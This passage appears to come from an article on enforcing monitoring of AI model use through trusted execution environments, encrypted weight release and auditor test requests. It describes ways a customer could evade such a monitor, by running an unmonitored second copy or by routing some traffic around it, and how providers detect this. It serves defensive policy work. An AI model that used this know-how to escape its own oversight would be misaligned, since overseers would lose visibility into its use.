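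A signed summary covers only the requests that reached the monitor. A dishonest customer could send its ordinary traffic through the attested system and the rest through a second copy of the model. If the weights are kept secret, the provider can prevent this by delivering them encrypted and having its key server release the key only to a TEE that also contains the monitor. The customer then has no usable copy of the model outside the monitored environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same key-release method, but for preventing theft of a model on a customer's premises.

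This protection is weaker on the customer's premises than in a data centre run by somebody else, because the customer has physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks, and the customer may be the one the provider is trying to check. That risk is probably acceptable when the customer is a hospital, but a provider would have good reason to insist on a neutral data centre for a highly capable model and an unknown customer.

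An outside auditor can test whether the monitor sees all the traffic. The auditor sends harmful test requests through the normal product, choosing ones the monitor reliably flags, and checks that each produces an alert. If the customer routes 10% of requests around the monitor, 30 test requests have a 96% chance of revealing the bypass. The test works only if the customer can't recognise the test requests, and it doesn't cover the weeks between audits.

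These measures cannot enforce monitoring on a customer that already holds the weights, as is normal with an open-weight model. The customer can attest one copy and run another in private, and the first machine's hardware report will not reveal the second copy. The supplier can then rely only on licence terms and whatever audits the customer accepts.

Attestation can still help such a customer convince others that its model is monitored. The software company that sells a medical note-writing model to 200 clinics could use it to show each clinic that a particular monitor checked every response the clinic received. The clinic already has the request and the response, so it can verify the signed statement without giving anyone else access to its notes.
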